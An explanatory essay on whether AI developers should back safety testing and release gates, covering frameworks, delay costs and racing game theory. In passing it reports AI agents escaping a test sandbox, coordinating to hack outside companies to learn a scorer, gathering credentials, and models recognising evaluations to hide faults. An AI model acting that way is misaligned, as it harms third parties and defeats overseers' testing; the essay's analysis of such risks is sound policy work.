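# Should AI companies support safety testing and framework requirements that slow their own releases?

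## What does it mean for a company to support a requirement that slows its own releases?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available at a given time. They write, program, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier developers are the companies that train them: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and perhaps a few more. In September 2026, the newsletter writer Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up.

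The major developers already test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. In 2026, some of them asked governments to make such tests compulsory. When OpenAI asked California to add rules to the state's AI safety law, Fortune (2026) said the request broke with the assumption that all companies prefer fewer regulations. Requirements that slow releases differ in what they hold back, for how long, and on whose authority.

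### From pretraining to release

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model, the developer feeds it vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but follows instructions poorly.

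Later training makes the model useful. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program, and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Employees start using the model internally, often before this training ends, to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Before release, the developer's staff or outsiders test the model for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards. Finally, the developer releases the model to the public or to selected customers.

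A delay can fall at any of these points. Anthropic's latest one comes at the start of development. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Customers lost nothing when Anthropic announced it, because the current models stay on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. A Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, adds that Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier the same month. A developer can also interrupt work on a model midway, as OpenAI says it did in September.

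A company can also finish a model and then restrict how its own staff use it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says the company required an alignment evaluation (a check on whether a model keeps to what people intend) before its Astra model could be used more widely inside OpenAI. Anthropic plans to try a narrower restriction. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will not use that model to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would like an industry-wide waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

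Most of the public argument concerns the last point, just before release. A delay there doesn't stop internal use, because the developer already has the working model on its own computers. Employees can go on using it to write software or prepare the next model. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. In September, Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

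Delaying a release mainly guards against what customers, including malicious ones, might do with a model. It does much less to prevent harm that starts inside the company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. That happened during a test, so a rule about public release would not have covered it. Amodei's proposals also expanded beyond release over the year. In June he wanted the government to have power over a model's deployment, and by the end of November, according to Mathur, he also wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use.

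### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI, some from legislatures and some from industry. It found the same four duties in all nine: to have a framework, assess the risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary.

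Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help an untrained person plan how to make a dangerous virus.

1. The test. The developer recruits 200 volunteers without training in biology. Half of them work on a harmless stand-in for the task with the model's help, and half with an ordinary search engine. Ten of the second group produce a workable plan, against 30 of the first. (Specialists call this a human uplift study. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, lists it beside two other common kinds of test: red-teaming, in which people play the part of attackers, and automated benchmarks.)
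2. The capability threshold. The framework sets the line at a doubling of the success rate. The model has tripled it, so it is over the line.
3. The required safeguard. Above the line, the framework calls for a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and the filter must withstand 100 hours of attack by hired experts.
4. The decision. The experts get through on the third day. Under the framework the developer may not release the model. Its engineers repair the filter, a second team fails to break it three weeks later, and the model goes out.

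The release was delayed those three weeks because the filter was not ready, not because the model had a dangerous ability. If the engineers had built a sound filter while the model was still in training, crossing the threshold would have added little beyond the time for the tests. So a framework can have strict written requirements without delaying a release, and a missed release date is as much evidence that safety work began late as that the model is dangerous.

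The developer also evaluates itself at each of the four steps. It picks the test, sets the threshold, chooses the safeguard and decides whether the safeguard has worked. If the framework is only a voluntary commitment, the developer can change the threshold when a model crosses it. Wilson complained in 2024 that nothing stopped companies from releasing models that they had themselves found unsafe.

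### Disclosure and release gates

Governments can attach two different duties to this procedure. A duty to disclose would require the developer in the example to publish its framework and perhaps its test results. The developer could still release the model on the fourth day with the filter broken, as long as it was honest about the problem. A release gate would bar the developer from releasing the model until the filter worked.

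Only the gate necessarily holds a model back. Disclosure can slow a company indirectly, since reports take time to write and managers may choose to wait if one is embarrassing. Where a law also requires a developer to follow its published framework, a promise to hold back unsafe models gains some legal force, though the developer still wrote the promise. The frontier AI laws of California and New York are mostly disclosure requirements. CSIS describes them as requiring developers to disclose basic precautions, and in both states developers may decide whether to use an outside auditor.

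Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, is the clearest proposal from inside the industry for a gate on releases. It is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test each AI model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release if the risk was unacceptable.

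Mandatory testing acts as a gate only if there is a condition the model can fail, someone other than the developer judges the result, and someone has the power to stop the release. The federal government's testing arm, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to examine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but the companies take part voluntarily. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major labs already test their models, and bring in third parties to test them, but that the tests have no "teeth". So when a company says it supports mandatory testing, it matters a great deal whether it would also let a failed test stop a release.

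### Alone, jointly or under law

A company that favours slowing down can slow its own releases, promise to slow down together with its rivals, or back a law that binds them all. People who ask why a company lobbies for restraint while it keeps releasing models usually treat these three options as one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out a plan that partly separates what a company does alone from what it does with others. In the first step, each company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and Amodei thinks some of this coordination would need government support to be lawful. The third is coordination between governments worldwide. His aim is "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so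 that safety work can keep up. He says explicitly that it does not mean halting.

A company that refuses to slow down alone while favouring a law that would slow its releases may be hypocritical, but it may also be consistent. Axios makes the standard comparison to the prisoner's dilemma, which a small example with made-up numbers can illustrate. Two developers each decide whether to wait for a safeguard or to hurry. The table ranks the outcomes for the first developer from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The second developer's ranking is the same with the roles swapped.

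| | Rival waits | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company hurries** | 4 | 2 |

The company gains a point by hurrying whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival hurries. The rival reasons in the same way, so both hurry and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both waited. A law that fines anyone who hurries can change this. If the fine is worth 2 points, hurrying yields 2 against a rival that waits and 0 against one that hurries, while waiting still yields 3 and 1, so both wait. Any fine worth more than 1 point has this effect. The company's preferences have not changed. Without the law, it refuses to wait alone because it would get 1 instead of 2, but it favours the law because both companies would then wait and it would get 3.

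A company that didn't care about market share would still have a reason to want the law, because one careless developer can endanger the public even if all the others are careful. Mathur reports that Amodei uses this argument to explain why voluntary commitments fall short.

A joint promise falls awkwardly between the other two. It aims for the same payoff of 3, but each party does best if it breaks its word while its rival keeps to the agreement, so the promise is only as reliable as the means of checking it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verification for this reason, and OpenAI said that it would admit them too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that laws take time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. On November 30, OpenAI proposed common limits on capability that would loosen as safeguards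 improved. It argued that the limits should be common partly because its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

The table proves less than companies sometimes want it to. It holds only if the law covers every rival that matters and if waiting alone is the worst outcome. Whether waiting alone is the worst outcome depends on how long the wait is and how dangerous the model is, and Anthropic did postpone its pretraining without a law. Consistency is also no evidence of sincerity, since a company might back a law because it expects the law to fail or to burden its competitors more. In Fortune's report on the California request, one expert suspected that preventing a catastrophe was only part of OpenAI's purpose.

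### The main positions

Supporters of binding gates want the law to block a model's release until it meets a safety standard. Anthropic has argued for this since June 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI's requests to Congress in September included evaluation gates before deployment, though Lehane would apply frontier rules only to the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems.

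People who favour only voluntary measures would let developers decide whether to test and whether to delay a release. The federal executive order of June 2026 took this approach by letting companies decline the government testing it offers.

Supporters of disclosure-only rules would require developers to show their safety work but let them decide whether to release a model. Anthropic held this view in 2025. Amodei says the risks were still too poorly defined at the time for anyone to write good rules against them.

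Opponents of any slowing hold that speed is itself the national interest. Alberto quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump's administration also issued the voluntary testing order, so the White House partly supports both sides. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans in Congress have largely followed Trump's lead on regulation, and that Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027.

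Others think that testing and pacing are too little and that development should stop. Amodei (2026) rejects this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Thezvi has asked him whether he would still object to an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party, including China.

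## What does a delay for safety testing cost, and what does it buy?

How much a delay sets a company back depends first on its length, and testers seem to get far less time now than they did in 2023. OpenAI allowed six months to test GPT-4, released that year, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. By April 2025 its testers had days, sometimes less than a week. City AM relied on a Financial Times report, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes the same report as showing a cut from months to days. One tester called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should have been growing more cautious.

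### How long testing takes

Outside testers have also had little time since then. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects dates from testers' reports and from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a new model. The testers in the table are METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do; the UK government's AI Security Institute; and SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

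| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | most of the work in one week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | access seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | eight days |

Comparing GPT-4's six months directly with SecureBio's eight days would be unfair, because a developer's own staff also test a model, often while it is still in training, and an outside group usually examines only one kind of danger. The Financial Times comparison is fairer because it covers the same company at two dates, though it relies largely on accounts from unnamed testers.

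The US government asks for more time than any of these testers got. President Trump's order of June 2026 invites developers to submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can't easily check how much of that time the government uses, because the White House has kept its testing framework confidential and neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already run more than 40 evaluations when it signed its latest agreements with developers, though that count doesn't show how long each one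 took. Some of the evaluations covered unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, which let testers see what a model could do if its protections failed.

Safety testing can delay a release by less time than the testing takes, because testers can start before training ends. Say a developer finishes training on day 30 and its testers need 15 days. If they wait for the finished model, the release slips to day 45. If they start on day 20 with a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), it slips only to day 35, but they will have examined a slightly different model from the one customers get. SecureBio worked on two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, and the UK institute had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing a checkpoint is faster but a little less reliable, so a developer that wants both speed and assurance has to repeat at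 least some tests on the finished model.

### What the developer pays

A delayed model costs its developer the revenue it would have earned in the meantime, plus whatever the developer loses from customers who leave and don't come back:

cost of delay = (yearly revenue the model would add × weeks of delay ÷ 52) + customers lost for good

Anthropic published revenue figures when it listed its shares in November 2026. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $71 billion on September 30 to $81 billion on October 31, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. If a new model added 10% to the October figure (an assumption for illustration, not a number from Anthropic), it would bring in an extra $8.1 billion a year. A six-week delay would then forgo $8.1 billion × 6 ÷ 52, or about $0.93 billion, not counting any lost customers.

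The result depends heavily on the assumed percentage. The next table shows the forgone revenue, in billions of dollars, for delays of eight days (SecureBio), 30 days (Trump's order), six weeks (the example) and 90 days.

| Delay | Model adds 5% | Model adds 10% | Model adds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 30 days | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.34 |
| 6 weeks | 0.47 | 0.93 | 1.87 |
| 90 days | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.01 |

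It is hard to say which column is most accurate. Anthropic's run rate grew by 14% in October, a few weeks after it released Claude Opus 5.5, but the company was growing so fast that it would have grown a good deal without the release. If the run rate kept rising by $10 billion a month during the six weeks, the forgone revenue would be about $1.0 billion instead of $0.93 billion. On the other hand, new models often come with lower prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions with new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A new model can therefore add less revenue than the increase in use suggests.

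Forgone revenue also overstates forgone profit, because the developer has to pay for the computers that answer customers' requests. Computing and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If Anthropic could save that share on every sale it didn't make, a six-week delay would cost it about $0.42 billion. It can't save all of it, because it has promised Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, and it owes most of this however little computing it uses. But it also rents computers on short contracts, which Nolan says cost it significantly more, and it could cut back on those first. If the 10% is right, a six-week delay would probably cost Anthropic between $0.42 billion and $0.93 billion.

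Anthropic could afford a delay. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale then raised another $81.3 billion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had put off the first stage of training for an advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft, and that stronger safeguards could hurt its competitive position. The shares still sold at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The delay plainly didn't deter these buyers, but this is weak evidence that investors accept such caution, since they may have cared more about growth.

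### Lost customers and lost leads

Anthropic could easily lose more from customers leaving than the $0.93 billion direct cost of the delay. If customers who provide 1% of its run-rate revenue left for two years, it would lose $0.81 billion a year, or $1.62 billion in total.

Anthropic's customers may be able to leave quickly. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that many large clients have no long-term contract, and that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025. The company has since come to rely less on a few accounts. Customers outside the largest five provided about 79% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 64% in the first quarter.

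That third quarter is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. Quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi blames this largely on the models, because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions seasonal effects and trouble over how Anthropic retains customers' data. Anthropic was behind for much of the quarter, yet its revenue still grew by almost half. Customers without contracts can also come back as easily as they left, and thezvi expects Anthropic to recover because he thinks Opus 5.5 is again the best model on sale. This suggests that falling behind rivals briefly slows a developer's growth but doesn't usually lose it customers for good, though one company's experience in a booming market isn't enough to establish that.

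Falling behind is also common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A developer that delayed a release by six weeks would therefore lose most of a typical lead. If rivals kept to their schedules, a developer that waited eight weeks might never lead with that model.

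How much money a delay costs depends on why customers pay for a new model. If the extra 10% of revenue lasts only while the model is the best available, it totals about $1.09 billion over that whole period. The first six weeks of delay cost $0.93 billion of that, the seventh costs the rest, and further weeks cost nothing more. If the extra revenue comes from the model being better than its predecessor, each week of delay costs about $0.16 billion, however many rivals have moved ahead. Most real cases must be a mixture. A programmer may switch to whichever model ranks highest that month, while a bank that has built Claude into its software is more likely to wait for the next Claude.

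A model's commercial life is short even without rivals. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in late September and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, also a gap of about seven weeks, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A model held back for six weeks would come out just before its successor if the successor stayed on schedule. If the delay also pushed back the successor and the model after that, the developer would lose six weeks of revenue with every generation.

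### What users go without

Delaying a release also hurts users. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped write, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and describes useful applications in healthcare, research and education. During a delay, these people still have the current models but go without the improvements. Some of that loss is permanent. For example, a hospital that gets a better diagnostic tool six weeks late can't go back and use it on the patients it saw in between.

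Part of the loss is money. If all of Anthropic's $600 million in price cuts and discounts had come with new models, holding those models back for six of the quarter's thirteen weeks would have cost customers about $280 million. This is an upper limit because some of the discounts were contractual.

Delay can also hurt safety when defenders are waiting for the model. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations for cybersecurity and biomedical work. If a hospital's security team has to wait for such a model, the hospital is exposed for longer to attackers who already have something similar. Releasing a model to vetted users first reduces this risk while the developer finishes the safeguards for everybody else. It helps students and small businesses less, because they would get access last.

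Who loses most from a delay depends on whether one developer waits or all of them do. If Anthropic alone delays a model, it loses the most, because its customers can use OpenAI's or Google's models instead. If every developer delays, none falls behind the others, but the whole public has to wait. People who favor a joint slowdown because it does the companies little harm should count this larger loss to users, and the objection that delays hurt users is weaker when only one company has stopped.

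### What the tests find

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested their new models and could not rule out that the models would give a beginner meaningful help in making biological weapons. The developers released them with extra safeguards as a precaution, although the tests had not proved that the models were dangerous. In these cases, the time spent on testing led to added protection for the public without preventing the models' release.

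Tests can also stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it didn't reliably stay within the limits users set. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but thought such choices shouldn't rest on a company's voluntary process alone. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the point, since nobody would let a carmaker sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

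These cases are real, but they don't show how much a week of delay improves safety. Measuring that would require knowing how often a fault occurred before and after the repair. The federal testers' 40 evaluations don't help measure it, because an evaluation may find nothing, or find something that the developer ignores.

Extra time can help testers find rare faults because it lets them run the model more times. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in *n* test runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, 700 runs give about an even chance of seeing it and 3,000 runs give a 95% chance. Short questions take seconds, so testers can get through 3,000 of them in an afternoon. But if each run is a long task that takes a day, testers who have eight days need 375 copies of the model working at once to reach 3,000.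 Models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves over many steps, so a testing period that was long enough for a chatbot may be much too short for an agent.

Rare faults remain hard to find even with plenty of time. The same 3,000 runs have only a 0.3% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a million runs. But if 700 million people each used a model with such a fault once a week, it would occur about 700 times in the first week. The harm could range from a nuisance, if the fault produces wrong cooking recipes, to a disaster, if it produces even one working recipe for a pathogen.

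### What the tests miss

The probability calculation holds only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which has become less safe to assume. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Suppose a model with the one-in-1,000 fault recognises nine tests out of ten and never shows the fault in those. The fault would then appear in one test run in 10,000, and the chance of finding it in 3,000 runs would drop from 95% to 26%. If the model recognised every test, more weeks of the same tests would never reveal the fault, and testers would need tests that look more like real work.

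Barez raises a similar doubt about repairs. Training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying fault in place, so he asks for evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to skip this step. It can retrain on a failed test within days and pass, yet still not know whether it has fixed the fault. A delay is worth more if the developer spends part of it on new tests that its engineers haven't seen.

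Baronchelli's research shows that testing each agent alone doesn't always predict how a group will behave, because the size of the group can change the outcome. Longer tests of a single agent can't solve this problem. Customers now run many agents together, and a laboratory that wanted to cover such use would have to test groups of several sizes, which multiplies the work.

Other problems appear only when customers use the model. Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Observer reports revenue of $33.2 billion for those months, so these customers brought in between $1.7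 billion and $2.3 billion. Much of their use may be harmless, since a customer can break commercial terms without doing anything dangerous. But the total is more than the revenue forgone in the example's six-week delay, so monitoring customers after release and cutting some of them off may cost a developer more than waiting does. Tests before release can't replace that work, because they can't show who the customers will be.

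### Work that continues during the delay

A company can keep using a model internally while it delays the release. Anthropic acknowledged the danger of this in its prospectus, telling investors that using AI to speed up its own research could make its models' abilities grow "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures (quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*). A six-week delay may therefore give safety researchers six weeks to test one model while internal use brings the next, more capable model closer. On balance, they may gain little time or even lose some.

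*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes starting the wait earlier, before the developer uses a model internally. The developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights) for each new checkpoint. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer's staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, partly because some problems, such as those involving groups of agents, long tasks or memory, take longer to surface in more capable models. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early.

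Training would continue during the wait. annawang argues that if the rule stopped training too, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, because each one would delay training. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a much longer delay, under which developers could do AI research only with AI models trained at least nine months earlier.

If testing the finished model takes 30 days anyway, a 10-day ban on internal use can run at the same time without postponing sales, but the developer's researchers lose ten days of work with the new model. Neither the revenue formula nor the table above includes that loss. For a company that believes its next model depends on its current one, it could be larger than the loss from a delayed release.

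### Harm during the tests

Testing can do damage, as it did when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Baronchelli cites the case, which confirms his point about groups, but adds that it doesn't show how likely the model OpenAI shelved in September was to cause harm.

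Anthropic also had incidents, in which four of its models got into other organisations' real systems without permission during exercises that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early model gained administrator access, collected credentials, changed settings and read somebody's personal information. An outside company had supplied the testing environment, which allowed internet access although the instructions forbade it. Anthropic attributes the incidents to this misconfiguration and says its own investigation found no sign of models deliberately evading oversight or coordinating with one another. The Indian Express reports these conclusions from the prospectus.

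Longer testing in a poorly isolated environment would only have given the models more time to do damage. The incidents are therefore a reason to have rules about how developers test, as well as how long. Such rules could require independent checks that a test environment is cut off from the internet.

They also led Anthropic to suspend certain cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training exercises. That was sensible, but while the suspension lasts, the company learns less about what its models can do in the field where they had just caused trouble. If it keeps to its release dates in the meantime, it will release models it knows less about.

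### Who pays and who benefits

The owners of the systems in those incidents had no say in when or how to run the tests. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality, and factory smoke is the usual example. A delayed release works the other way, because the developer pays for the delay and most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people.

The six-week delay can show how far the two points of view diverge. All the numbers here are invented except the $0.93 billion. Assume that six weeks of testing lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, that the developer would bear a tenth of the damage through lawsuits, fines and lost business, and that users lose $0.5 billion by waiting. An accident that did $200 billion of damage would then make the testing worth 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, to everyone together. The developer's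 share of this is only $0.2 billion. It would lose $0.93 billion to save $0.2 billion, so it releases the model. Society would lose at most $1.43 billion to save $2 billion, so it would be better off if the developer waited. ("At most", because customers who don't buy the new model keep their money or spend it with a rival.)

If the damage would be below $143 billion, waiting isn't worth it for anyone. Above $930 billion, the developer would choose to wait anyway. Between those figures, a developer that follows its own financial interest releases a model that society would prefer it to hold back. The exact range means little because it comes from made-up numbers, but a range like this will exist whenever most of the damage falls on others and users lose only a moderate amount by waiting.

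Defenders of speed can reply that the benefits of a release also go largely to other people. Users often gain far more from a model than they pay for it, and a cure that researchers find with its help may benefit people who have never used AI. This is a fair point. In the same example, if the six-week delay cost users more than about $8.4 billion, instead of $0.5 billion, the developer would be more cautious than society wanted rather than less. Such a delay is hard to justify when the tests look only for minor faults, but much easier when they check whether the model could help someone cause a pandemic.

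Making the developer pay for more of the damage would narrow the gap. In the example, its interests would match society's if it paid for 65%. If it paid for all the damage, it would delay too readily, because it would ignore what users lose from the delay. Developers already face some pressure of this sort. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic a formal demand for information about the safety of its products. Anthropic has warned investors that the scrutiny could force it to change how it tests and releases models.

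But a company can't pay out more than it owns. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion when it listed, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and the like, and an accident large enough to bring enormous claims would also destroy much of that value. Liability therefore gives a developer too little reason to delay a release to prevent the very worst accidents, so the case for requirements that apply before release is stronger for those accidents than for ordinary faults.

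## Why would a company that wants caution still hurry?

A developer that would bear only a tenth of the damage from an accident has reason to release too early even if it has no rivals. Competition is a separate problem, because it can make a company hurry towards a disaster that would ruin the company itself, even while its managers sincerely wish that everybody would slow down. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had acted together.

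Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but found it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard if both men want it. The answer depends largely on how dangerous hurrying is for the companies themselves.

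### Two games

Suppose two companies, A and B, earn 10 each if both wait for a safeguard. If only one hurries, it takes customers from the other and earns 14, while the other earns 6. If both hurry, neither gains an advantage, and they earn 10 each again. But if either company hurries, there is some chance of a disaster that wipes out the earnings of both. The tables show expected earnings, with A's first in each cell. For example, at a 10% chance of disaster, a company that hurries alone can expect 90% of 14, or 12.6.

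| 10% chance of disaster | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 5.4, 12.6 |
| **A hurries** | 12.6, 5.4 | 9, 9 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with the disaster now included in the payoffs. Each company hurries whatever the other does, and both get 9 instead of 10. Even if A knew for certain that B would wait, A would still hurry, because it would get 12.6 instead of 10. Only something that changes the payoffs can help, such as a fine or the prospect of retaliation.

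| 40% chance of disaster | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 3.6, 8.4 |
| **A hurries** | 8.4, 3.6 | 6, 6 |

With the greater danger, A prefers to wait if B waits, since 10 is more than 8.4, but still prefers to hurry if B hurries, since 6 is more than 3.6. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, both waiting and both hurrying, and credible information may be enough to get the companies to the better outcome, where both wait. If A thinks B will wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth 10*q* + 3.6(1 − *q*) and hurrying is worth 8.4*q* + 6(1 − *q*), so waiting is better when *q* is above 60%.

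The dilemma turns into an assurance game when the chance of disaster passes about 29%. At 30%, A must be 93% sure that B will wait before it waits too, but at 60% it need only be 27% sure. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found a similar turning point in 2025, where restraint becomes stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

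Hassabis's and Amodei's statements fit either table, because in both the companies would rather all wait than all hurry. Amodei's worry about enforcement suggests he has the dilemma in mind, since companies in an assurance game wouldn't need enforcement if they could see what their rivals were doing.

### What makes cooperation easier

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of the problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, AI developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. They choose only once, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, so they can't see what a rival does and respond.

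Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked how companies might escape the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They named five factors that favour cooperation, each corresponding to something in the tables above.

| Factor | In the example |
|---|---|
| High trust | A's estimate of the chance that B will wait |
| Shared upside | the 10 that each earns if both wait |
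| Low exposure | how little A loses by waiting while B hurries |
| Low advantage | how little A gains by hurrying while B waits |
| Shared downside | how badly both do if both hurry |

When a company gains little by hurrying alone, a much smaller risk of disaster is enough to turn the dilemma into an assurance game. If hurrying alone moved only 1 unit of business from one company to the other, instead of 4, the hurrying company would earn 11 and the other 9, and the game would change at a 9% chance of disaster instead of 29%. The advantage may be small at present, since the median lead at the frontier has lasted only about seven weeks. Askell and colleagues also doubted that the first mover always wins, since later companies can build on the leader's research and know more about the market and the rules.

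They added that the race to develop AI may go on indefinitely. In that case, a company with a wide lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, but one with a narrow lead has to keep hurrying to stay ahead. Short leads may therefore reduce what a company gains from each release while leaving no company secure enough to slow down.

Askell and colleagues analysed companies as if they cared only about profit. They chose this assumption as a worst case and didn't believe it. They also warned that treating companies this way can make the assumption come true.

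### Racing and pacing

The companies in the tables choose once, but real ones can watch each other and change their plans every week. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh work out when companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them.

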